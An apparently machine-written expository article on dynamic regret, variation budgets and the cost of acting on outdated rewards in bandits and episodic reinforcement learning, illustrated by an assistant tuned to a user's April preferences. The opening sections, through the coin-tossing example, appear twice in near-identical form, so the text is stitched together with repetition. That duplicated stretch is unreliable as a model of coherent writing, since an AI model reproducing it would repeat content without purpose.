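# How much is lost by optimizing a policy against an outdated reward: dynamic regret under a variation budget

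## How the loss from an out-of-date reward is measured

Dynamic regret is the total reward that a decision rule loses over a period, compared with taking the best action at every moment. Researchers in online learning and reinforcement learning use it when the reward changes while they are maximizing it. For example, suppose a company tunes a language-model assistant in April to a user who is learning to program and likes long answers that explain every step. By October she knows the language and wants only the code, but the assistant still writes long answers. The April ratings were accurate and the tuning worked as intended, so the loss comes entirely from the change in her preferences since April.

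### Bandits and episodes

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of repeated choice under uncertainty. There are $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. In each round $t$, a policy (a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action) picks one action $a$ and receives a noisy reward with mean $r_t(a)$ between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other actions are not observed. For the assistant, the actions are styles of answer, and the company learns only how the user liked the answer she got. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) gives as one application a website that fits its recommendations to users whose tastes are initially unknown. In the classical bandit, $r_t(a)$ is the same in every round, while in the non-stationary bandit it can change.

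In a bandit, an action has no effect on later choices, but in reinforcement learning it also changes the situation, or state, in which the next choice is made. An episode is a run of several such steps, after which the process starts again. For example, a ten-turn conversation is one episode, and misreading a request in the second turn can spoil the remaining eight. The comparison therefore uses the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where rewards may change from one episode to the next but the effect of actions on states stays fixed. One of its motivating examples is a person who teaches a robot by giving rewards that depend on how far the robot has progressed.

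### Dynamic and static regret

Write $a_t$ for the action that the policy takes in round $t$. Dynamic regret and static regret are then, in expectation over any randomness in the policy,

$$\mathrm{DReg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a r_t(a)-r_t(a_t)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{SReg}_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t).$$

Dynamic regret compares the policy with an oracle that takes the best action in each round, while static regret compares it with the single action that would have done best if held throughout. The formulas differ only in whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the sum over rounds. A sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, so dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret. Fei and colleagues prove the same inequality for episodes, and note that the two regrets are equal when one policy is optimal in every episode.

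The gap between them can be the whole story. Take 200 rounds and two actions: A, the long explanation, and B, the bare code. For the first 100 rounds A has mean reward 0.9 and B has 0.5. Then the user's wishes switch, and for the last 100 rounds A has 0.5 and B has 0.8. An assistant that gives the long explanation every time collects 90 + 50 = 140. Giving the bare code every time would have collected 50 + 80 = 130, so A is the best fixed action and the assistant's static regret is zero. The oracle collects 90 + 80 = 170. The dynamic regret is 30, all of it from the rounds after the switch, at 0.3 a round. If both halves were ten times as long, static regret would still be zero and dynamic regret would be 300. Anyone who graded the assistant by static regret alone would give it a perfect mark for never noticing that the user had changed. (A policy that did notice at once would collect 170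 and have a static regret of −30, which is an odd way to record a success.)

In the example, the best fixed action is right half the time. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, construct a case where it is never right. The decision is a number $x$ between −1 and 2, and its cost is $x^2$ in the first half of the $T$ rounds and $x^2-2x$ in the second. The best decision is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed decision is $1/2$, which costs $1/4$ too much in every round, so its total cost exceeds the oracle's by $T/4$.

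Dynamic regret has the opposite weakness, because the oracle may know things that nobody could have learned in time. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two actions. One succeeds with probability 0.8 in every round. The other succeeds with probability 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin tossed afresh each round. An oracle that sees the coin averages 0.9, while a policy that sees only past rewards averages at most 0.8, so even the best possible policy has a dynamic regret of 0.1 per round indefinitely. The paper finds the opposite problem with a relative of static regret that compares the policy with the best single action given the initial rewards. When the coin is tossed only rarely, the best policy beats that benchmark by nearly 0.1 per round. A large dynamic regret is therefore evidence of a poor policy only where a better one was available.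 In the spring-and-autumn case a better policy was clearly available, since the new preference lasts for 100 rounds and a few questions would have uncovered it.

### The variation budget

Without some limit on how the reward moves, no policy can promise much. The limit that most of the theory uses is the variation budget, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi introduced in the 2013 paper for changing cost functions and carried over to bandits in 2014. It is a number $V_T$ such that

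$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_a\big|r_t(a)-r_{t-1}(a)\big|\le V_T .$$

The variation of a reward sequence is the sum, over all pairs of neighbouring rounds, of the largest change in any action's mean reward. If ten actions' mean rewards all change by 0.1 at once, the variation grows by 0.1, not 1. If only one action's mean reward changes, rising by 0.2 and later falling back, the variation grows by 0.4 even though the net change is zero. A regret bound stated in terms of the budget $V_T$ covers every reward sequence whose variation stays within that budget, including the most damaging one.

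The budget puts no condition on timing. Here are two paths of five rounds each, both of which start at the April rewards and end at the October ones:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual path, action A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Gradual path, action B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | |
| Largest change | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
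| Abrupt path, action A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Abrupt path, action B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Largest change | | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both paths use up a budget of 0.4. A policy that stays with A throughout loses 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 on the gradual path and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 on the abrupt one, so the budget does not determine the loss even over five rounds. The loss can vary much more over longer horizons. The 200-round example also has a budget of 0.4, from a single jump, but its loss was 30 because this modest change went uncorrected for a long time. The bandit paper by Besbes and colleagues also shows that rewards can change in different ways under the same budget. It gives two pairs of wave-shaped reward paths, both with a budget of 3. One pair oscillates over the whole horizon, and the other changes only in the first third.

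The theoretical results depend on how fast $V_T$ grows with the number of rounds $T$. For changing cost functions, Besbes and colleagues proved that if $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the worst-case regret of every policy, and that if it grows more slowly, some policy's average regret per round approaches zero. For bandits, the best achievable regret is of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in the number of actions $K$.

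The coin-tossing example shows that the budget also depends on how the mean reward is defined. If the second action's mean is 0 or 1 according to the coin, it changes by 1 in about half of all rounds, and the expected variation is $(T-1)/2$, which grows in proportion to $T$. But the rewards are indistinguishable from those of an action with a constant mean of 0.5, which has zero variation. Learning to program is a real change in a user, but a user who wants long answers on some days and short ones on others, with no learnable pattern, is better described as noisy. Real people will often be somewhere between, and I don't think the mathematics can determine which description to use.

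## How the loss from an out-of-date reward is measured

Dynamic regret is the total reward that a decision rule gives up over time compared with taking the best action at every moment. Researchers in online learning and reinforcement learning use it when the reward they want to maximize changes while they are maximizing it. For example, a company might tune a language-model assistant in April to a user who is learning to program and likes long answers that explain every step. By October she knows the language and wants only the code, but the assistant still writes long answers. The April ratings were accurate and the tuning worked, so the loss comes entirely from the change in her preferences since then.

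### Bandits and episodes

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest model of repeated choice under uncertainty. There are $K$ actions and $T$ rounds. In each round a policy (a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action) picks one action $a$ and receives a noisy reward whose mean $r_t(a)$ is between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other actions stay unknown. For the assistant, the actions are styles of answer, and the company learns how the user liked the answer she got but not how she would have liked the other one. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) gives as one application a website that fits its recommendations to users whose tastes it does not know at the start. The mean $r_t(a)$ is the same in every round of the classical bandit but can change between rounds in the non-stationary bandit.

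In a bandit, an action has no effect on later choices, but in reinforcement learning it also changes the state, or situation, in which the next choice is made. An episode is a run of several such steps, after which the process starts again. For example, a ten-turn conversation is one episode, and a misread request in the second turn can spoil the remaining eight. Policies are therefore compared by their expected total reward over the whole episode. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, study the case where rewards may change from one episode to the next but the effect of actions on states stays fixed. One of their motivating examples is a person who teaches a robot by giving it rewards that depend on how far the robot has progressed.

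### Dynamic and static regret

Write $a_t$ for the action that the policy takes in round $t$. Dynamic regret and static regret are then, in expectation over any randomness in the policy,

$$\mathrm{DReg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a r_t(a)-r_t(a_t)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{SReg}_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t).$$

Dynamic regret compares the policy with an oracle that takes the best action in each round, while static regret compares it with the single action that does best over all rounds together. Their formulas differ only in whether the maximum is taken inside or outside the sum over rounds. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, so dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret. Fei and colleagues prove the same inequality for episodes, and note that the two are equal when one policy is optimal in every episode.

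Take 200 rounds and two actions: A, the long explanation, and B, the bare code. For the first 100 rounds A has mean reward 0.9 and B has 0.5. Then the user's wishes switch, and for the last 100 rounds A has 0.5 and B has 0.8. An assistant that gives the long explanation every time collects 90 + 50 = 140. Giving the bare code every time would have collected 50 + 80 = 130, so A is the best fixed action and the assistant's static regret is zero. The oracle collects 90 + 80 = 170. The dynamic regret is 30, all of it from the rounds after the switch, at 0.3 a round. If both halves were ten times as long, static regret would still be zero and dynamic regret would be 300. Anyone who graded the assistant by static regret alone would give it a perfect mark, although it never adjusted to the change. (A policy that adjusted at once would collect 170 and have a static regret of −30, which is an odd way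 to record a success.)

In this example the best fixed action is right half the time, but Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, construct a case where it is never right. The decision is a number $x$ between −1 and 2, and its cost is $x^2$ in the first half of the rounds and $x^2-2x$ in the second. The best decision is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed decision is $1/2$, and its cost exceeds the oracle's by $1/4$ in every round, or $T/4$ in total.

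Even the best possible policy can have a large dynamic regret, because the oracle may use information that nobody could have learned in time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) give an example with two actions in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*. One action succeeds with probability 0.8 in every round. The other succeeds with probability 0 or 1, decided by a new toss of a fair coin each round. An oracle that uses the result of the toss averages 0.9, while a policy that has only past rewards to go on can do no better than 0.8, so its dynamic regret is at least 0.1 per round. They find the opposite problem with a relative of static regret that compares the policy with the best single action given the initial rewards. When the coin is tossed only rarely, the best policy beats that benchmark by nearly 0.1 per round. A large dynamic regret is therefore evidence of a poor policy only if a better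 one was available. One clearly was in the spring-and-autumn case, since the new preference lasts for 100 rounds and a few questions would have uncovered it.

### The variation budget

Without some limit on how the reward moves, no useful guarantee on dynamic regret is possible. The limit behind much of the theory is the variation budget, which Besbes, Gur and Zeevi introduced in the 2013 paper for changing cost functions and carried over to bandits in 2014. It is a number $V_T$ such that

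$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_a\big|r_t(a)-r_{t-1}(a)\big|\le V_T .$$

The variation of a reward sequence is the sum, over consecutive rounds, of the largest change in any action's mean reward. If ten actions all move by 0.1 at once, the sum grows by 0.1, not 1. If an action's reward rises by 0.2 and later falls back, the sum grows by 0.4, although the net change is zero. A regret bound in terms of the budget $V_T$ covers every reward sequence whose variation is at most $V_T$, including the worst one.

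The budget puts no condition on timing. Here are two paths of five rounds each, both of which start at the April rewards and end at the October ones:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual path, action A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Gradual path, action B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | |
| Largest change | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
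| Abrupt path, action A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Abrupt path, action B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Largest change | | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Both paths use up a budget of 0.4. A policy that stays with A throughout loses 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 on the gradual path and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 on the abrupt one, so the budget does not determine the loss even over five rounds. Over more rounds, the same budget can allow a much larger loss. The 200-round example also has a budget of 0.4, from a single jump, but the loss there was 30 because a modest change went uncorrected for a long time. In their bandit paper, Besbes and colleagues also illustrate that a budget does not determine when rewards change. They use two pairs of wave-shaped reward paths, both with a budget of 3. One pair oscillates over the whole horizon, and the other changes only in the first third.

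The theoretical results depend on how fast the variation budget $V_T$ grows with the number of rounds $T$. Besbes and colleagues proved, for changing cost functions, that if $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the worst-case regret of every policy. They also proved that if $V_T$ grows more slowly, some policy's average regret per round goes to zero as $T$ increases. For bandits with $K$ actions, the best achievable regret is of order $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to a factor logarithmic in $K$.

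The coin-tossing example shows that the budget also depends on how the mean reward is defined. If the second action's mean is 0 or 1 according to the coin, it jumps by 1 in about half of all rounds, and the expected variation is $(T-1)/2$, which grows in proportion to $T$. But nobody could tell these rewards from those of an action with a constant mean of 0.5, for which the variation is zero. If a user wants long answers on some days and short ones on others, with no pattern anyone could learn, it makes more sense to call her ratings noisy than to call her preferences changing. By contrast, a user who wants different answers because she has learned to program has changed. Real people will often be somewhere in between, and the mathematics does not determine which description to use.

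In episodic problems, the variation budget sums changes in reward over steps as well as episodes. Work on non-stationary reinforcement learning usually defines this budget as in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which takes the largest change in reward over all states and actions between consecutive episodes at each step, then adds these up. Differences in reward between steps of the same episode don't count. A separate budget covers changes in the transition probabilities. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses both budgets, and Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, combines a budget for changes in the mean rewards with another for the amount of noise.

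Another measure counts the changes instead of adding up their sizes, which gives four for the gradual path in the table and one for the abrupt path. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) argue in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* that this count can be far too pessimistic, since a poor action that improves a little but stays poor should not be a problem for a good learning algorithm. They count only the rounds in which a different action becomes the best, which happens once on each path.

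Path length, another common measure, adds up how far the best decision moves from round to round. *Improved Analysis for Dynamic Regret of Strongly Convex and Smooth Functions* (Zhao and Zhang, 2020) gives two small examples in which one of path length and variation is large and the other is small. In the first, two options swap places every round, and the better one leads by only $1/T$. The path length grows in proportion to $T$ while the variation stays near 1, and a policy that sticks with one option loses only about a half in total. In the second, both options get worse by one half in one round and better by one half in the next, and the same option always stays ahead. The path length is zero while the variation grows in proportion to $T$, and a policy that always picks the leader loses nothing. Something similar would happen with a user who rates everything more generously on some days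 than on others. The variation budget therefore gives a valid upper limit on the harm from change, but that limit can be very loose.

### Lag and the sources of error

The lag, $\ell$, is the number of rounds between the round whose reward an estimate describes and the round in which the policy acts on that estimate. Zhao and Zhang analyse a greedy rule that always plays the best decision of the previous round, so its lag is one. The April assistant's lag grows by one every round because nobody updates it. If the company retuned it to the latest reward every 50 rounds, the lag would rise from 1 to 50 and then return to 1. An estimate that averages several months of ratings has no single lag because the ratings differ in age. A lag causes no loss while the reward stays the same. In the 200-round example, an estimate from round 1 is still exact in round 100 but badly wrong in round 101.

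An old estimate is only one reason why a policy can fall short of the oracle. The estimate may also be noisy, or the optimizer may not have finished its work. In October, when B is better than A by 0.3, the three look like this:

- The estimate is old. The company knows exactly what the user wanted in April and tunes the assistant fully to it. The assistant picks A and loses 0.3 a round. A million more April ratings would not change that.
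- The estimate is noisy. The company has a dozen ratings from this week, and by bad luck they favour A. More ratings from this week would cure it.
- The optimizer has not finished. The estimate is current and correct, but the tuning stopped when the assistant picked B only 70 per cent of the time, so it loses 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 a round.

In practice, the errors from drift, noise and unfinished optimization interact. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, split the error of an estimate from a sliding window of recent data into a part due to change within the window and a part due to noise. A longer window averages out more noise but includes older data. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) also includes the error from unfinished optimization, for an algorithm that follows a moving optimum in small steps. That error fades as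 the steps accumulate, but the errors from noise and drift remain. A larger step size raises the noise error in proportion to the step size and lowers the drift error in inverse proportion to its square, so no step size removes both.

Stopping optimization early can increase the loss while the reward estimate is current but reduce it once the estimate is out of date. Suppose tuning to the April ratings had stopped when the assistant picked A 70 per cent of the time. It would have lost 0.12 a round in April, when A was better by 0.4. In October it would lose 0.21 a round, against 0.3 for the fully tuned version. The two questions are therefore how much loss a lag of a given length causes when the reward can change only by a limited amount, and whether optimizing harder against the old estimate adds to that loss.

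## What a lag costs when the old reward is known exactly

Suppose the company knows the user's exact mean reward for every style of answer $\ell$ rounds ago, and has tuned the assistant to always pick the style with the highest old reward. The variation budget then limits the loss from this greedy policy, and the proof takes a few lines.

### The loss in one round

In round $t$ the policy takes the action $\hat a$ that was best in round $t-\ell$. Let $a^*$ be the action that is best now. The drift $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the old and the current mean reward of any action. Let $g$ be the old lead of $\hat a$ over $a^*$, that is, $g=r_{t-\ell}(\hat a)-r_{t-\ell}(a^*)$. It cannot be negative, because $\hat a$ was the best action at the time. Adding and subtracting the old rewards gives

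$$r_t(a^*)-r_t(\hat a)=\big(r_t(a^*)-r_{t-\ell}(a^*)\big)-g+\big(r_{t-\ell}(\hat a)-r_t(\hat a)\big)\le 2\varepsilon-g.$$

The first bracket is how much the reward of $a^*$ has risen from its old value, and the last is how much the reward of $\hat a$ has fallen. Neither can exceed $\varepsilon$. In the spring-and-autumn example, A led by 0.4 in April and the drift by October is 0.4, so the loss is at most 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 a round. The actual loss is 0.3, because A's reward fell by 0.4 but B's rose by only 0.3.

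If the drift is below half the old lead over every rival, $2\varepsilon-g$ is negative for each of them, so no rival can have overtaken the old choice and the lag costs nothing. For the April assistant, that means any drift below 0.2. The gradual path of five rounds from the previous section shows this for an assistant that keeps acting on the rewards of round 1:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
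|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift since round 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Largest possible lead of B over A, $2\varepsilon-0.4$ | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Actual lead of B over A | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loss from staying with A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If A leads by only 0.02, a drift of just over 0.01 can make it the wrong choice, but the loss is then tiny. A drift of $\varepsilon$ causes a loss of at most $2\varepsilon$ a round, and the loss can be that large only if the two actions were tied under the old reward. So for a given drift, a stale reward does the most harm when the old rewards of the two actions were nearly equal.

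### The total over many rounds

Write $v_s$ for the largest change in any action's mean reward between rounds $s-1$ and $s$, so that the $v_s$ add up to at most $V_T$. The drift over a lag of $\ell$ rounds is at most the sum of the changes on the way:

$$\varepsilon_t\le v_{t-\ell+1}+v_{t-\ell+2}+\dots+v_t .$$

Now add up the drifts of all rounds. The change $v_s$ appears in the sums for rounds $s$, $s+1$ and so on up to $s+\ell-1$, which is at most $\ell$ rounds. After that, the old reward already includes it. The drifts therefore add up to at most $\ell V_T$, and the total loss is at most

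$$2\ell V_T .$$

The leads $g$ only lower this. The sum starts at round $\ell+1$ because the policy has no reward to act on in the first $\ell$ rounds, when it may lose up to 1 a round.

With $T=1000$ and $V_T=2$, rewards change by 0.002 a round on average. The regret from a lag is then at most 200 for a lag of 50 rounds and at most 40 for a lag of 10. The bound does not depend directly on the horizon $T$, so another 1000 rounds would add nothing to it if the user's wishes stopped changing after round 1000, but would double it if they kept changing at the same rate.

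Two nearly tied actions are enough to approach the factor 2. Suppose A starts at 0.51 and B at 0.50, and in a single round A falls to 0.41 and B rises to 0.60, so $V_T = 0.1$. A policy with a lag of 50 keeps choosing A for 50 rounds and loses 0.19 in each, for a total of 9.5, compared with $2\ell V_T = 10$. The smaller A's initial lead, the closer the loss comes to 10.

This can't go on forever, though. Each time, the rival gains while the chosen action loses, so the best available reward goes up, and it can't go above 1. A second way of adding up the losses takes this into account. Let $M_t$ be the best mean reward in round $t$. The policy's action was worth $M_{t-\ell}$ under the old reward, so it is worth at least $M_{t-\ell}-\varepsilon_t$ now, and the loss is at most $M_t-M_{t-\ell}+\varepsilon_t$. In the sum over rounds, the $M$ terms cancel except for the last $\ell$ and the first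 $\ell$. That leaves $\ell$ differences, each of which is at most 1 and also at most $V_T$. The total loss is therefore at most

$$\ell\,\big(V_T+\min(1,V_T)\big).$$

This equals $2\ell V_T$ when $V_T\le 1$ and is smaller when $V_T>1$. With $V_T=2$, it gives 150 instead of 200 for a lag of 50, and 30 instead of 40 for a lag of 10. For a lag of one round, Campolongo and Orabona (2021) use the same cancellation in *A closer look at temporal variability in dynamic online learning* to prove that a learner that always plays the previous round's best decision loses at most $V_T$ plus a constant.

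For large budgets the loss can come close to $\ell V_T$. Suppose two actions have rewards 1 and 0.9 and swap rewards every 50 rounds, for 1000 rounds. A policy with a lag of 50 always picks the action that was best 50 rounds earlier, so it is wrong in every round from 51 to 1000 and loses 0.1 each time, 95 in total. Each of the 19 swaps changes the rewards by 0.1, so the budget is 1.9 and $\ell V_T$ is also 95. A policy that never updated would be wrong in only half the rounds and lose 50.

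Regular updating can therefore do worse than no updating, even when past rewards are known exactly. Campolongo and Orabona give a version with two options whose losses alternate between 0 and 1. A learner that always picks the option that did better in the last round loses 1 in every round, $T$ in total, while a learner that keeps either option throughout loses about $T/2$. Their remedy is to minimize the last round's loss plus a penalty for moving away from the current decision. The regret against a comparison sequence with path length at most $\tau$ is then of the order of the smaller of $V_T$ and $\sqrt{T(1+\tau)}$. The penalty makes the policy less than fully greedy, and a later section covers how that affects the loss from a lag.

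### Estimates that stay in use

If the estimate is never refreshed, a change in round $s$ counts in all $T-s+1$ remaining rounds, and the bound becomes $2TV_T$. Since no policy can lose more than 1 a round, this bound is informative only if $V_T$ is below one half. With $T=1000$ and $V_T=2$, it gives 4000, four times the largest possible loss. The only strong guarantee for a frozen estimate is that its choice remains the best one for the entire period if $V_T$ is less than half that choice's original lead over every rival.

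Early changes do more damage to a frozen policy than late ones. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reflects this in its cumulative variation budget, which adds up, over all time steps, the variation since a fixed starting point. A change of 0.1 right after the start is counted at every later step, while the same change near the end is counted only once or twice.

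If the company instead refreshes the estimate every $\ell$ rounds, each change still counts in at most $\ell$ rounds, so the bound is again $2\ell V_T$. The worst case requires every change to come right after a refresh. If the changes are spread evenly over time, a change counts in $(\ell+1)/2$ rounds on average, and for $\ell=50$ and $V_T=2$ the bound falls from 200 to about 102. Data delays add to the lag. If the company retunes every 50 rounds and its newest records are already 10 rounds old each time, a change can affect as many as 59 rounds.

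In these bounds, more frequent refreshing always helps, but Lee and colleagues challenge the common belief that it does. They derive a tighter upper bound on dynamic regret for a learner that pauses its updates part of the time, and in three simulated environments, pausing earned higher rewards than continuous updating. Their learner estimates values from sampled experience and forecasts future ones, so it is subject to errors that cannot occur with exact records. Their result is compatible with the bounds here, but it is a reason not to read $2\ell V_T$ as advice to retune as often as possible.

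### Episodes of several steps

The same argument works for whole policies in reinforcement learning. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the effect of actions on states stays fixed. A given policy then visits the same states with the same probabilities under the old and new rewards, so its expected total reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, or $H\varepsilon$ per episode. The policy that was best under the old rewards therefore loses at most $2H\varepsilon$ per episode, minus its old lead over the policy that is now best.

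The bound on the total loss over episodes depends on how the budget is defined. If the budget counts only the largest change at any step between one episode and the next, the total loss is at most $2H\ell$ times the budget, where the lag $\ell$ is now measured in episodes. The usual episodic budget also sums the changes over steps, and the total loss is then at most $2\ell$ times the budget.

Changing transitions make matters worse. For each state and action, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible next states, and let $\varepsilon_P$ be the largest such sum. After step $h$ there are $H-h$ steps left, worth between 0 and $H-h$ in total, so the change in probabilities shifts the expected remainder by at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon_P(H-h)$. Summing over the steps gives $\tfrac14H(H-1)\varepsilon_P$ for one policy. The loss compares two policies, which doubles this, so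 the loss per episode is at most

$$2H\varepsilon+\tfrac12H(H-1)\,\varepsilon_P .$$

In the ten-turn conversation, if the reward has drifted by 0.02, a policy optimized for the old reward loses at most 0.4 per conversation, out of a possible 10. If $\varepsilon_P$ is also 0.02, meaning that 1 per cent of the probability moves from some next states to others, the policy can lose another 0.9. Suppose a user used to reply to a clarifying question and now often leaves. She may rate each answer exactly as before, but the old plan for the conversation can fail because the later turns never happen.

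Lee and colleagues find the same pattern for discounted rewards, where a reward $h$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^h$. Their bound on forecast error multiplies drift in rewards by $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, which corresponds to the episode's length. It multiplies drift in transitions by the same factor times $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, long episodes and rewards up to 1, drift in rewards is multiplied by about 10 and drift in transitions by about 100.

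### Why no policy can do much better

In the worst case, a policy can't avoid the loss even if it uses the whole history of exact rewards, not just the most recent one. Split the $T$ rounds into blocks of $\ell$ rounds. At the start of each block, draw one of the $K$ actions at random. Give it the reward $\Delta=V_T\ell/T$ for the whole block, and give all the others 0. No action's reward changes by more than $\Delta$ at each boundary between blocks, and there are fewer than $T/\ell$ boundaries, so the variation stays within $V_T$.

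The newest feedback that the policy has is $\ell$ rounds old, so in every round it comes from an earlier block. It contains no information about the current draw. Whatever the policy does, it picks the good action with probability $1/K$ and loses $\Delta$ otherwise. Its expected total loss is

$$T\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\Delta=\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\ell V_T .$$

This loss is an average over all draws, so every policy loses at least this much on some reward sequence. The construction requires $\Delta\le 1$, or equivalently $V_T\ell\le T$, to keep rewards between 0 and 1. If $V_T\ell$ is larger, a gap of $\Delta=1$ fits within the budget and the loss is $(1-1/K)T$.

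With $T=1000$, $V_T=2$ and a lag of 50, the gap is 0.1. Any policy then has a worst-case loss of at least 50 with two actions and 90 with ten, while the greedy policy loses at most 150. With a lag of 10, these bounds fall to 10, 18 and 30. A better optimizer or more old records cannot close much of the distance between the lower and upper bounds, but a shorter lag reduces both in proportion.

Two published lower bounds use a similar idea with a lag of one round. In Campolongo and Orabona's version, the learner picks a number, and its loss is half the squared distance to a target that jumps at random between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The best guess is 0, so the expected regret is at least $\sigma^2T/2$, while the variation is at most $2\sigma T$. They use this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret of order $V_T^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ below 1. *Tracking Slowly Moving Clairvoyant* (2016)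 gives the counterpart for path length, showing that a learner with exact information about the whole loss function can achieve regret proportional to the path length, but not to any smaller power of it.

These lower bounds depend on changes in the reward that nobody can predict. A user who is learning to program, however, will probably need less explanation each month, and a company that anticipated this could keep its regret on her below $\ell V_T$.

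### Late gradients

Researchers have mostly studied late but exact feedback in online convex optimization, where the learner picks a point in a convex set and incurs a convex loss. This setting includes random choice among $K$ actions, since each point can represent a set of action probabilities. The feedback for each round is the gradient of the loss at the point played. *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2024) allows each gradient its own delay, so that the gradient of round $t$ arrives at the end of round $t+d_t-1$. A delay of $d_t=1$ is the ordinary case in which the learner can use the gradient in the next round, which corresponds to a lag of one.

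Their first algorithm, DOGD, takes one step against each gradient as it arrives. Let $D$ be the diameter of the set, $G$ the largest gradient norm, $\bar d$ the average delay and $d$ the maximum delay. Let $P_T$ be the path length of any sequence of decisions with which one compares the learner. Its regret against that sequence is then at most

$$(2D+P_T)\,G\sqrt{\bar dT}+C .$$

The term $C$ is zero if the gradients arrive in the same order as their rounds, even if they are all late. Otherwise it is the smaller of $TGD$ and $2dGP_T$.

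The order in which gradients arrive matters because of what Wan and colleagues call comparator drift. Suppose the gradient of round 3 arrives before that of round 2. The learner's second step then uses the gradient from round 3, and its third step uses the one from round 2. The proof matches the second step with the second comparison decision, $u_2$, but the gradient belongs with $u_3$. Correcting this mismatch adds up to $G$ times the distance between $u_2$ and $u_3$ to the regret bound, and the third step adds up to the same amount again. If the best decision never moves, that distance is zero, so the term does not appear in earlier work on static regret with delays. The bound $2dP_T$ on the total mismatch comes from the same kind of counting as $2\ell V_T$, because each movement of the comparison sequence can enter only a limited number of corrections.

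Delay still adds regret when the gradients arrive in order, because the learner has moved away from the point where each gradient was measured by the time it uses that gradient. DOGD limits this error by taking smaller steps when more gradients are outstanding, but this makes it slower to follow a moving target. This is why $P_T$ and the average delay multiply each other in the bound.

A second algorithm, Mild-OGD, runs several copies of DOGD with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well on the feedback so far. When feedback arrives in order, this lowers the regret to order $\sqrt{\bar dT(1+P_T)}$. For a path length of 24, the factor that depends on $P_T$ falls from 25 to 5. If feedback can arrive out of order, the maximum delay $d$ replaces the average delay $\bar d$. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst-case rate cannot be improved, and that every algorithm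 can have regret proportional to $T$ once the delay is long enough. This happens, for example, if the best decision can cross the whole set every 50 rounds and feedback can be more than 50 rounds late.

In-order arrival is a reasonable assumption for some systems. Wan and colleagues cite parallel computing, where gradients usually finish in the order they were started. The assumption is less plausible for feedback from people. In advertising, another of their examples, a user may click immediately or long after seeing the ad, and the company has to wait to learn that someone won't click.

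The rates are also not very informative over short horizons. With $D=G=1$, $T=1000$ and $P_T=2$, the explicit DOGD bound for feedback that arrives in order is 894 when every delay is 50 and 400 when every delay is 10, while the most any learner could lose is 1000. The bound of $\ell(V_T+1)$ for exact old rewards gave 150 and 30, but the two bounds are not directly comparable because one uses variation and the other path length. If nothing ever changes, the greedy policy on exact old rewards loses nothing after the first $\ell$ rounds, while the gradient bounds are still of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The gradient bounds remain useful when costs change a lot from round to round but the best decision stays fixed, a case where $\ell V_T$ is too large to be useful.

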